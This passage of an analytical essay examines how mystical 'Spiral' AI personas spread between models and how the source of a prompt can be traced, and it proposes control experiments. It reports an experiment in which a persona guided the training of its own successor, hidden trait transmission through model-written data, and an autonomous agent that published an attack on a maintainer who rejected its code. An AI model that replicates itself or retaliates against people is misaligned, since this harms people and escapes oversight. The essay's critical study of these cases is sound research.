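There is better evidence that models share some of the relevant dispositions. Lu and colleagues studied three models from different companies: Google's Gemma 2, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3. They placed roles on a scale from the default Assistant to characters such as bards and ghosts, and the roles' positions correlated at more than 0.92 between every pair of models. The models agreed less on finer distinctions, and on the third most important scale Gemma had almost nothing in common with the other two. Broad types might therefore transfer more easily than individual characters.

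The researchers also pushed the models away from the Assistant by changing their internal activations as they generated text. Although the prompts asked for sober roles such as lawyer or debugger, Llama and Gemma switched to mystical, poetic prose when pushed far enough. Qwen more often claimed to be a human with a birthplace and years of experience. A seed might similarly move a model away from its default persona without specifying much about the new one. But the researchers changed the activations directly, so this doesn't show that any particular seed has that effect.

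To study persona drift, they ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with another model playing the user. Conversations about coding and writing caused far less drift than emotional or self-reflective ones. The wording of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in how Assistant-like the next reply was, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. So how Assistant-like a reply was depended more on what the user had just written than on how Assistant-like the model had been before.

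People who move a persona to a new model also bring their own way of talking to it. They may ask whether it remembers them, or tell it that it has woken up. Such messages could recreate much of the persona even if the pasted prompt had no effect. When a transfer seems to work, the user's messages may therefore have contributed more than the prompt did.

Claude has shown signs of a similar tendency without any seed. Hacker News commenter nightpool quotes a passage about conversations between two copies of Claude from a system card, the report Anthropic publishes with a new model. In 90 to 100% of these conversations, the copies quickly began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. The commenter attributes the passage to the Claude Opus 4.5 card, but Lopez had already described the behaviour, known as "spiritual bliss", in Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

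Lopez thinks that spiritual bliss and the Spiral Personas are the same phenomenon. Several readers of the survey pointed out that Claude's training data ended before the surge of April 2025, so Claude can't have learned the behaviour from the Spiral posts that followed. This is good evidence for a shared disposition, though the disposition may still come from older texts that both companies trained on, such as science fiction about machines becoming conscious. The resemblance is also limited, since a warm conversation about consciousness is very different from a persona that asks its user to spread seeds.

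Research on jailbreaks suggests the same. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found that models with similar internal representations tend to share vulnerabilities.

A model can have a disposition that it doesn't show unprompted. Lopez suspects that almost any model will produce a Spiral Persona for a user who wants one, while GPT-4o was nearly alone in producing them spontaneously. Lopez found one case in which the user seems to have used only DeepSeek. The kind of user may matter as well. A reader of the survey compared two tests of how models respond to delusional users. Claude Sonnet 4 did badly on Spiral-Bench, in which another model plays an eager seeker, but well on a test by Tim Hua, whose simulated users had typically just been through something like a divorce or job loss.

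### A control that would separate the explanations

Nobody seems to have compared a full seed with a shuffled seed, a few theme words and no seed at all, across several models. Here is how the four conditions would look for an invented seed:

| Condition | What the model receives before the first question |
| --- | --- |
| Full seed | You are Osric Penhale, keeper of the lighthouse on Gannet Rock. Speak plainly, mention your goat once in every reply, and never say goodbye. |
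| Shuffled seed | goat every the say Penhale on keeper never once your Rock are reply lighthouse and plainly of Gannet You in goodbye mention Osric Speak |
| Theme words only | lighthouse, sea, solitude, plain speech |
| No seed | Nothing |

The researcher should start each chat with memory and custom instructions turned off, and record the exact model version. They should ask the same questions in every condition, and keep them as dull as possible because of what Lu and colleagues found about the user's latest message. For example, "What did you do this morning?" would allow the Osric persona to appear without prompting it.

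People who don't know which condition a reply came from should then score it twice, once for the type of character and once for arbitrary details such as the goat. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Full seed | Shuffled seed | Theme words only | No seed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt carries the persona | Type and details | Scattered details | Little | Nothing |
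| Prompt triggers a disposition | Type, perhaps with details | Type, if some word sets it off | Type | Type, now and then |
| Texts in the training data | Type and details | Type and details, if the name is enough | Perhaps the type | Usually nothing |
| Fine-tuning on the persona's output | Type and details | Type and details | Type and details | Type and details |

The test needs a harmless mystical character, such as a sage who lives in a library, as well as the lighthouse keeper, because few models have any tendency to become a lighthouse keeper. If the theme words alone often produce the sage but hardly ever the keeper, the models are probably disposed towards mystical characters in particular. If full seeds work equally well for both, the seed text is probably the main cause of the persona.

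The weakness of shuffling is that a capable model may put 24 words back in order. If the model answers as Osric and includes the goat, it has probably worked out the instructions. A longer text, or one that mixes the words of several seeds, would be harder to reconstruct.

To test the prion comparison, a researcher could also write eight versions of the seed, each with a different name, place and animal, and remove those details from the replies. A reader would then try to match each reply to its seed. A reader who guessed would be right about one time in eight. One who was always right would have received three bits of information, enough to pick one item out of eight. If readers did no better than chance but always recognised a lonely keeper in the replies, the seed would be triggering the persona and conveying little else.

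This wouldn't cost much. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a success rate of 50% and one of 30%, a researcher needs about 90 chats in each condition. Five models and four conditions would therefore require about 1,800 short chats. Spreading the 90 chats in each condition over ten seeds would be better than using one seed for all of them, since a single seed may have quirks of its own.

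### Learning the persona in training

A model can also pick up a persona by training on text about that persona, as the stories about Sydney show. This explanation was easy to rule out for Spiral Personas in early 2025, because the then-current models predated most of the posts. Models released in 2026 have probably learned from at least some of those posts, so a Spiral-like reply today could come from the posts, an older disposition or both.

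The persona's absence from a new model would be just as hard to interpret, because the developers might have acted to prevent it. Lopez advised AI companies to remove Spiral material from their training data, and OpenAI reportedly trained later models not to support "awakened" personas.

One worry is that each generation of models will learn the persona from the last and express it more strongly. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small scale in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. (An operation is "idempotent" if repeating it has no further effect.) They fine-tuned a model on examples of a trait, had it produce new text, trained the next generation on that text, and repeated the process. One of their seven traits, "bliss", was a mystical persona much like the Spiral ones, and its sample reply mentions the Spiral and a "dyad". Another model rated the strength of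 the trait in each generation's replies from 1 to 100.

The result depended mainly on how they trained each generation:

| Training | Starting point for each generation | Usual result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On example replies | The original model | Trait held steady or faded |
| On free-form documents | The original model | Trait held steady or faded, but grew in 12 of 270 trials |
| On preferences between two replies | The original model | Trait mostly held steady |
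| On preferences between two replies | The previous generation | Trait often grew, sometimes to an extreme |

In preference training, the model learns to favour one reply over another. Here the favoured reply came from the latest generation and the rejected one from the original model, so when training continued from the previous generation, every round pushed in the same direction. If users like the trait, a company that keeps updating one model on their preferences could do something similar by accident. Extreme versions tended to write worse, in very short and repetitive sentences.

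The other cases of growth were fragile. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples, but almost disappeared when that model had learned from 26. Roe and colleagues repeated several cases in which a trait had grown during training on example replies, using new random numbers. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs that kept the same first model, but in only one of 170 that retrained it.

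With enough examples, the bliss persona lasted for at least 20 generations without growing stronger. Details in a chain of retellings are much less durable, but the comparison is a little unfair because the score measured only the type of persona. A generation could get full marks for mysticism after losing every name and phrase the first one used. The experiments also used small training sets and only 12 test questions for each trait, so they are weak evidence of what happens when a company trains a new model on a large part of the internet.

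Developers increasingly fine-tune models on text that other models wrote, so a persona could also spread this way without anyone intending it, and it might not be visible in the text. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect called subliminal learning. A model with a preference for owls wrote strings of numbers that seemed unrelated to owls, and a second model trained on those numbers acquired the same preference.

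The effect seems to require closely related models. Traits passed between two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, but not from GPT-4.1 nano to Qwen2.5. Hidden signals of this kind are therefore a poor explanation for a persona that moves from GPT-4o to Claude. They are more plausible between two versions of the same model, and searching the training data for the persona's name or favourite words would not reveal them.

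### An experiment in deliberate replication

In 2026, researchers tested whether a persona could help train its own successor, in work connected with *The Artificial Self*, a paper on whether an AI system's "self" is a single conversation, the trained model or a persona that might move between models. They took a prompt for an "Awakened" persona from Reddit and used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. That version rated the persona poorly, so they first fine-tuned it on 224 conversations to make it more receptive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped write the conversations, partly by playing a user who enjoyed talking to the persona.

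The researchers then gave the fine-tuned model the persona's prompt and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 ask it what a successor should preserve. Claude turned the answers into a list of topics, behaviours, vocabulary and things to avoid. Claude and the fine-tuned model followed this list to produce 50 new conversations, which the researchers used to train a fresh copy of GPT-4o. They also trained Llama 3.3 on the same conversations, which was a harder test because GPT-4o had written the replies.

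To see whether training had changed the models, the researchers showed each one seven descriptions of an identity, under random labels, and said that it might be switched to any of them. The model rated each from −2 to +2. The preference score is the rating for the Awakened identity minus the average for the other six. These are the results without the persona's prompt, averaged over four trials:

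| Model | Rating of the Awakened identity | Preference score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o before training | −0.50 | −1.08 |
| GPT-4o, researcher-guided training | +1.50 | +0.88 |
| GPT-4o, persona-guided training | +2.00 | +1.38 |
| Llama before training | Not given | +0.25 |
| Llama after training | Not given | +0.42 |

Fine-tuning changed GPT-4o's ratings, but nearly all the change came from the Awakened identity. The other six identities averaged about +0.6 in all three GPT-4o models (the second-to-last column minus the last).

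The researchers also conclude that the persona's own instructions worked better than theirs, but the evidence for this is weak. The two trained models' average ratings differ by half a point, or two points in total across four trials. The second model also learned from the first model's replies, so it too benefited from the researchers' choices.

The result for Llama is weaker still. Its preference score for the Awakened identity rose by only 0.17, less than the 0.25 that would result from a one-step increase in a single rating in one of the four trials. Llama also slightly preferred the Awakened identity before any training, but Papadopoulos and colleagues had found that Llama 3.3 rarely wrote about such themes unprompted, so a model's stated preference for an identity may not predict how it behaves.

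For the second test, a recognition test, the original persona (the first fine-tuned model with the prompt) wrote 50 questions. For each question, it was given its own answer beside another model's and had to identify its own. If it couldn't tell the other model from itself, its accuracy should be about 50%.

| The other answer came from | Original picked its own answer |
| --- | --- |
| The same model with the prompt | 52% |
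| Persona-guided GPT-4o with the prompt | 58% |
| Fine-tuned Llama with the prompt | 52% |
| Untuned GPT-4o with the prompt | 22% |
| The same model without the prompt | 96% |
| Persona-guided GPT-4o without the prompt | 98% |
| Untuned GPT-4o without the prompt | 100% |

Fifty questions are too few to show that the copying succeeded, though the researchers take the 58% and the 52% for Llama as signs that it did. The true rate behind the 58% could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 71%. The usual statistical test would detect a difference from chance only if the original was right at least 33 times out of 50, and a judge with a true accuracy of 65% would score lower than that about half the time.

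A bigger problem is that the original model chose untuned GPT-4o's answer over its own 39 times out of 50, even though GPT-4o had the same prompt but none of the special training. The original could evidently tell the two apart, but it judged the untuned model more genuine. A score near 50% therefore doesn't prove that two models are indistinguishable, because the original could distinguish them every time and still choose the other model's answer on half the questions.

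The researchers also changed the judge's instructions after seeing early results. Under the first instructions, the original chose the fine-tuned Llama over itself 74% of the time, apparently because it favored exaggerated versions of the persona. After they added a warning against caricature, the figure fell to 48%. They disclosed the change, and the warning was reasonable, but the result depends heavily on how the instructions are worded, and the new instructions needed to be tested on a fresh set of questions.

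In the rows where the other model had no prompt, the original recognised itself almost every time, even when the two models were otherwise identical. Fine-tuning changed how GPT-4o rated the persona, but the recognisable voice came mainly from the prompt. The experiment therefore supports transfer through prompts at least as strongly as it supports transfer through training.

The table also lacks a row for untuned Llama with the prompt, so we can't tell whether fine-tuning contributed to Llama's 52%. The prompt alone may have been enough, as it was for untuned GPT-4o.

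The researchers argue that GPT-4o was only just capable enough for personas to spread, and that newer models could replicate them with less help. This seems plausible, since current models can do much of the work of setting up a training run. But in this experiment the researchers chose the persona, prepared the first model and ran the training, so the results don't show what a persona could do without people who want it to succeed.

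Repeating the recognition test with a few changes could fix most of these problems with little work. The new test would include untuned Llama with the prompt, use several hundred new questions, and have a separate judge study labelled examples from both models before sorting new answers. The judge would not have its own version of the persona to bias its choices, so if it still scored close to 50%, the copy would be good.

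## How far a prompt's source can be identified

Someone who asks where a prompt came from may want to know which surviving copy is earliest, which text the others descend from, who posted it first, or whether a person or a model wrote it. These questions depend on different evidence and can have different answers, though people often treat them as one.

In the lighthouse family, copy E has the earliest date, but the reconstructed ancestral text matches none of the surviving posts. The account that posted E may not have been the first to post the prompt, since someone else could have posted it in May and deleted it. The tree also can't show whether a person wrote the prompt, because a model could have written every line on request.

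| Question | Best evidence | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which surviving copy is earliest? | Archived pages and reliable dates | Earlier copies that nobody saved |
| Which text is ancestral? | Shared errors and dangling references | The author's private drafts |
| Who posted it first? | Account records, links, the poster's own statement | Whether the poster wrote it |
| Did a person or a model write it? | Saved chats, edit histories, style | Who asked for the text and supplied the ideas |

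### A seed traced to a custom chatbot

Lopez tried to trace a 24-word seed that a user pasted into ChatGPT, very likely running GPT-4o, on 1 July 2025. It appeared to be part of a longer seed from a community around a custom chatbot called The Architect, which its maker had announced on 31 May. The seed reportedly produces the same persona in ordinary ChatGPT.

The overlap in wording is the best evidence for this link. Two people are very unlikely to write the same 24 words independently, so one text probably came from the other, or both came from an earlier source. The similar persona is weaker evidence, because many users have encountered a mystical persona without using this seed. The dates are consistent with the link but add little support, because other communities were also sharing seeds by then.

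Lopez also checked whether the user had been talking to The Architect itself, whose attached files might have explained some of the model's behaviour. A shared chat displays the name of any custom chatbot used, and this one displayed none. The Architect also nearly always mentions a "Codex" in its first few messages, but the model never brought up the word in this chat. The user was probably talking to ordinary ChatGPT, though a reader pointed out that the shared chat might leave out other files the user had given the model.

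The direction in which the text travelled is much less clear. Lopez allows that the user might have written the seed and shared it with the community. The short seed could be an extract from the long one, or somebody could have expanded the short seed later. If the short seed refers to something that only the long one explains, that would suggest that it is an extract. A date for the long seed would also help, but Lopez gives only the date of the chatbot's announcement.

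That announcement isn't a good starting date even for the persona. Evans (2025), in *Sir Robert Edward Grant and The Architect*, traces the persona to the night of 11 to 12 May, when the chatbot's maker was leading a tour of the pyramids. He uploaded ten years of his mathematical work to ChatGPT, which replied that it had awakened. The next day he introduced it to about 50 people on the tour, and some of them soon began talking to it. Somebody could therefore have written a seed for this persona 50 days before the July chat, rather than 31. He had already been calling ChatGPT "The Architect" while working on a book, so the name is older still. But the surge in Spiral Personas began in early April, so this chatbot can't be the source of the whole type.

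The maker says the model supplied much of the persona's mythology in response to his material. If so, the persona came from both him and the model, and only the full chat log could show which parts came from each.

Readers disagreed about what a human origin would mean. One argued that if the seed came from a spiritual teacher's followers, there was no AI agency left to explain, because people had designed prompts to call up a sage and repeated copying had refined them. Lopez replied that 24 words couldn't contain all the behaviour in the transcript, so the agentic behaviour must already have been in the model.

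Both arguments go too far. If a human wrote the seed, that would explain why the model began to talk like a sage, but not everything it did over a long conversation. But whatever the seed didn't specify could have come from the user's later messages or from stories the model had learned. Another reader saw the opening of the transcript as ordinary role-play, in which the user encouraged a character and the model kept adding to it. Lopez answered that a model playing a character with intentions can act on them, however mundane their origin. That is a good reason to worry about such characters, but it also means tracing the seed can't settle the argument about agency.

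### Weighing copying against coincidence

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a shared feature supports copying over independent invention:

```
                     chance of the feature if copied
likelihood ratio = -------------------------------------------
                   chance of the feature if written separately
```

A ratio of 1 means that the feature is not evidence for or against copying. Suppose a feature survives copying 95% of the time. For two themes, protocols and resonance, we can estimate the chance of appearing independently from how often they appeared in the texts that Papadopoulos and colleagues had a model write without any selection. The rate for the typo below is only an illustration, and so is our starting assumption, before considering the feature, that one pair of texts in 1,000 is related by copying.

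| Shared feature | Share of independent texts with it | Ratio | Chance of copying, if it was 1 in 1,000 before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Protocols" | 85% | 1.1 | about 1 in 900 |
| Resonance | 29% | 3.3 | about 1 in 300 |
| Odd typo | 0.1% | 950 | about 1 in 2 |

The last column is calculated by converting the starting chance to odds (1 to 999), multiplying by the ratio, and converting the result back to a chance. Even the typo makes copying only about as likely as not, because the starting chance was so low. A link from one post to the other would greatly raise that starting chance, so it makes sense to look for links before counting themes.

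The rates are uncertain partly because they depend on the request used to generate the texts. Rates from the researchers' more neutral request would give ratios of 0.96 for protocols and 4.1 for resonance. People outside a private chat usually don't know what request produced a seed, so it's safer to give a range. Rates for rare features are also limited by sample size. If a typo never appears in 1,000 independent texts, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, and the ratio as low as 320.

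The 95% figure also assumes nearly exact copying. If a model rewrote the text and corrected the typo 80% of the time, a surviving typo would still have a likelihood ratio of 200, but a missing typo would provide almost no evidence about the source.

Multiplying the ratios for several features works only if the features occur independently of each other. Suppose resonance and spirals each appear in 29% of independent texts. Multiplying their ratios gives 10.7, but if 80% of the texts that mention resonance also mention spirals, the second theme adds very little evidence, and the correct ratio for the pair is about 3.9. With five themes from the same mystical style, multiplying would give 377 when the true figure might be about 3. A better method is to have the suspected model write several hundred texts and count how often all the features appear together.

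For the traced seed, the likelihood ratio for copying over coincidence must be enormous. But the ratio between the user copying from the community and the community copying from the user is about 1, however long the matching passage is, because the shared words are equally likely either way.

### Posting rhythm on Moltbook

On Moltbook, it can be hard to tell whether a post came from an agent acting alone or from a person. A security failure let people post as any agent, and about 17,000 human accounts were behind the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of nearly 227,000 posts from the site's first two weeks to try to separate posts by agents acting alone from those by people.

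OpenClaw agents wake up on a regular cycle, and Moltbook's instructions told them to wait at least four hours between visits. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals, while a person would prompt an agent at irregular times. The measure was the coefficient of variation:

```
standard deviation of the intervals / average interval
```

An agent that posts at intervals of 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours scores under 0.2. One that posts at intervals of half an hour, half an hour, 1, 17 and 1 hours has the same average but scores over 1.6. Li could classify only the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts:

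| Coefficient | Li's interpretation | Share of classified accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

Li then looked for the first post on each of six subjects that had drawn attention, including consciousness, Crustafarianism and hostility to humans. None came from an account with clearly regular timing. Three came from accounts with irregular timing and one from an account in the unclear range. Li could not classify the other two by timing.

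Li also compared how common each subject was before and after a 44-hour shutdown, which forced owners to log their agents in again. Hostile posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06% of the total, which Li took as a sign that people had been keeping the subject going. Li attributed four subjects to people and one to the platform's own suggestions, and left one undecided.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Only 15.3% of the classified accounts were regular, so four accounts picked at random would include no regular ones about 51% of the time. The decline after the shutdown isn't a reliable sign of human involvement either, because the phrase "my human", which Li attributes to the platform's instructions, also fell to about a quarter of its earlier share.

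Searching for first posts also conflates the earliest text with the source of later ones. To find posts about consciousness, Li searched for words such as "awareness" and "existence". The first match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, which could hardly be the source of all 14,783 later matching posts and comments.

Li had no accounts of known type to test the method on, and relied mainly on the shutdown instead. Of the accounts that posted within six hours of the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, which Li took to mean that people had returned first. But Li also attributed a high share of accounts with regular timing over the next few days to agents resuming before their owners did. This explanation conflicts with the first, though the figures may be compatible.

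The shutdown may also have distorted the measure. Suppose an agent's posts are exactly four hours apart for ten intervals, with one additional gap of 48 hours around the shutdown. Its coefficient would be about 1.6, so it would count as human-influenced under Li's thresholds. Li describes excluding intervals under a second but doesn't mention excluding this gap.

Timing can also mislead in both directions, because an owner can schedule prompts at regular times and an autonomous agent that skips some visits will look irregular. About 82% of accounts posted too little to classify. Timing was also unrelated to promotional wording or owner type. Li interprets this as a sign that these measure different things, but it could equally mean that timing is a poor measure of human involvement. Li warns that errors may remain because the project took less than three weeks.

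It is still very plausible that people were behind many of the viral posts, since they could easily post as agents. But timing can't show whether a person was behind an individual account's posts or who wrote the text. A person may tell an agent to post something and leave the writing to the model, and an agent acting alone may post text that its owner put in its persona file. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) is more cautious about the same site, limiting its findings to "agent-like" text because it didn't check whether the accounts were non-human.

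### Whether a person or a model wrote the text

Timing is more useful alongside other evidence about the same agent. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, who had rejected its code for a widely used Python library. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) reports that the agent was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. A person could hardly have typed everything over that period, but could easily have sent a single instruction.

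The agent's owner later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack. In a follow-up post, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted alone, a 20% chance that the owner had directed it, and a 5% chance that a person had pretended to be an agent. The agent's posts had straight apostrophes and the formatting typical of a model, while the owner's statement had curly apostrophes and spelling mistakes. This suggests that different writers, or at least different software, produced them.

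The persona file was harder to attribute. Some of its lines had spelling mistakes and sounded human, while others read like a model's work. The agent could edit the file, and the owner didn't know when two of the most combative lines had appeared. Comparing the file with OpenClaw's default version shows which lines are new, but only a saved edit history could show who or what added them.

For longer texts, style alone is now good evidence. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access or list of candidates. These are some of the best results:

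| What the model had to identify | Success |
| --- | --- |
| Text written entirely by AI | 97%, with 0.01% of human texts wrongly flagged |
| AI wording of a person's ideas | 77 to 81% for the leading closed models |
| The lab, for text from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google | 98% |
| The lab, for text from eight other labs | At most 35% |
| The username behind a comment by a very active Reddit user | 69% |

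A long spore in English might be similar enough to these texts for the results to apply. The results are less likely to apply to a seed, because the texts used to test AI detection averaged 751 words, about 30 times the length of the traced seed. The second row is probably the most relevant to prompts, because people often tell a model what they want and ask it to write the seed. That row also includes human texts that a model had only lightly edited.

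Shorter texts can still be traced to a family of models, most reliably when the kind of text and the model version are familiar. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, trained a system to choose between five families, such as GPT and Claude, from 90 to 220 words of text. It estimates how probable each word would be for each family and picks the family that best explains the whole text. It was right 99.7% of the time on familiar kinds of text from familiar model versions. Its accuracy was 98.0% on new kinds of text written under a persona prompt, 84.3% on text from newer model versions, and 74.3% when both changes were combined.

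A seed from a recent model would probably be closest to the last case, where the system was wrong about one time in four. The system also assigns every text to one of the five families, even if the text came from somewhere else.

Detecting AI-written text can be much harder in other languages. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found that one public detector flagged 81.4% of human-written passages in Kazakh as AI. Such detectors are weaker than the best current models, but they are the ones many institutions can easily use.

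Mixed authorship is hard to detect even in English. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors on essays from before ChatGPT. The detectors rarely labelled these essays "AI", but the error rate was much higher when "mixed" labels also counted as AI use. A "mixed" result for a persona prompt is therefore poor evidence that a model helped write it.

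Even a perfect detector would identify only who or what worded the prompt. It couldn't show who posted the prompt first, or whether a model was rewriting someone else's original. If thousands of people have posted the same prompt, a model asked who wrote it may well name a prolific reposter.

### Naming people and reprinting seeds

Desai and colleagues found that when Claude Fable 5.2 reported at least 25% confidence in an author's name, the name was right 87% of the time. If that held for prompts, a list of 100 such names would include about 13 people who hadn't written the prompts attributed to them. A name from a model can suggest where to look for an archived post or a saved chat, but it isn't a good enough reason to identify somebody in public.

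What a researcher can responsibly say depends on the kind of evidence:

| Evidence | A supportable statement | What would go too far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The oldest archived copy comes from one account | This account posted the earliest copy found | Its owner wrote the prompt |
| Two texts share an odd typo | The texts are probably related | One particular person copied the other |
| A person publicly describes creating a chatbot | This person says they created it | They wrote the seeds that its users share |
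| A model recognises somebody's style | Nothing about that person without further evidence | They are the author |

The maker of The Architect promoted the chatbot himself and gave interviews about it, so it is fair to describe his public account. Lopez's evidence doesn't show that the maker wrote the seed. The user in the July transcript had shared the chat, but he had more reason to expect privacy because he revealed personal troubles in it and sometimes expressed delusional beliefs. Identifying him would add nothing to the evidence about the seed.

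Protecting privacy can make a finding harder to check. Lopez at first left out the user's messages because the transcript contained his full name and location. A reader objected that nobody could then judge how much of the story had come from the user, and Lopez posted screenshots of the opening. One or two independent readers could also see the whole transcript in confidence and report whether they agree with the interpretation.

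Shambaugh found clues to the location and background of the agent's owner but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. Before the owner came forward, Shambaugh had also suggested that the owner could prove ownership anonymously by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Matching keys would show that the sender controlled the account without revealing a name, but they wouldn't show who had written the persona file.

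Claims about people can also change as others repeat them. Li's study found irregular timing in 54.8% of the accounts with enough posts to classify. Shambaugh cited it as an estimate that "54% of moltbook activity came from humans masquerading as bots", which is a much stronger claim. In the same way, a finding that a named person posted the earliest known copy of a prompt could be repeated as a claim that they created the persona.

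Removing the account name doesn't always protect the writer. Anyone can search for an exact quotation, and models can now recognise many active writers by style. Desai and colleagues found that rewriting a text with AI gave only partial protection, and that deleting old posts doesn't remove them from models already trained on them. Invented examples are safer when the exact wording doesn't matter.

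Another risk of reprinting a working seed is that people will use it. At least one reader tried the traced seed after Lopez published it. The reprint may also end up in training data, so if the persona later appears in a new model, researchers won't be able to rule out that the reprint contributed.

A restricted archive can keep the original prompt available to people who need to check it. Researchers can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the exact text. Anyone with the same text will get the same hash, but the hash doesn't reveal the wording. Changing one character produces a completely different hash, so hashing each line separately would make variants easier to compare. Short stock lines are better left out because they are easy to guess.
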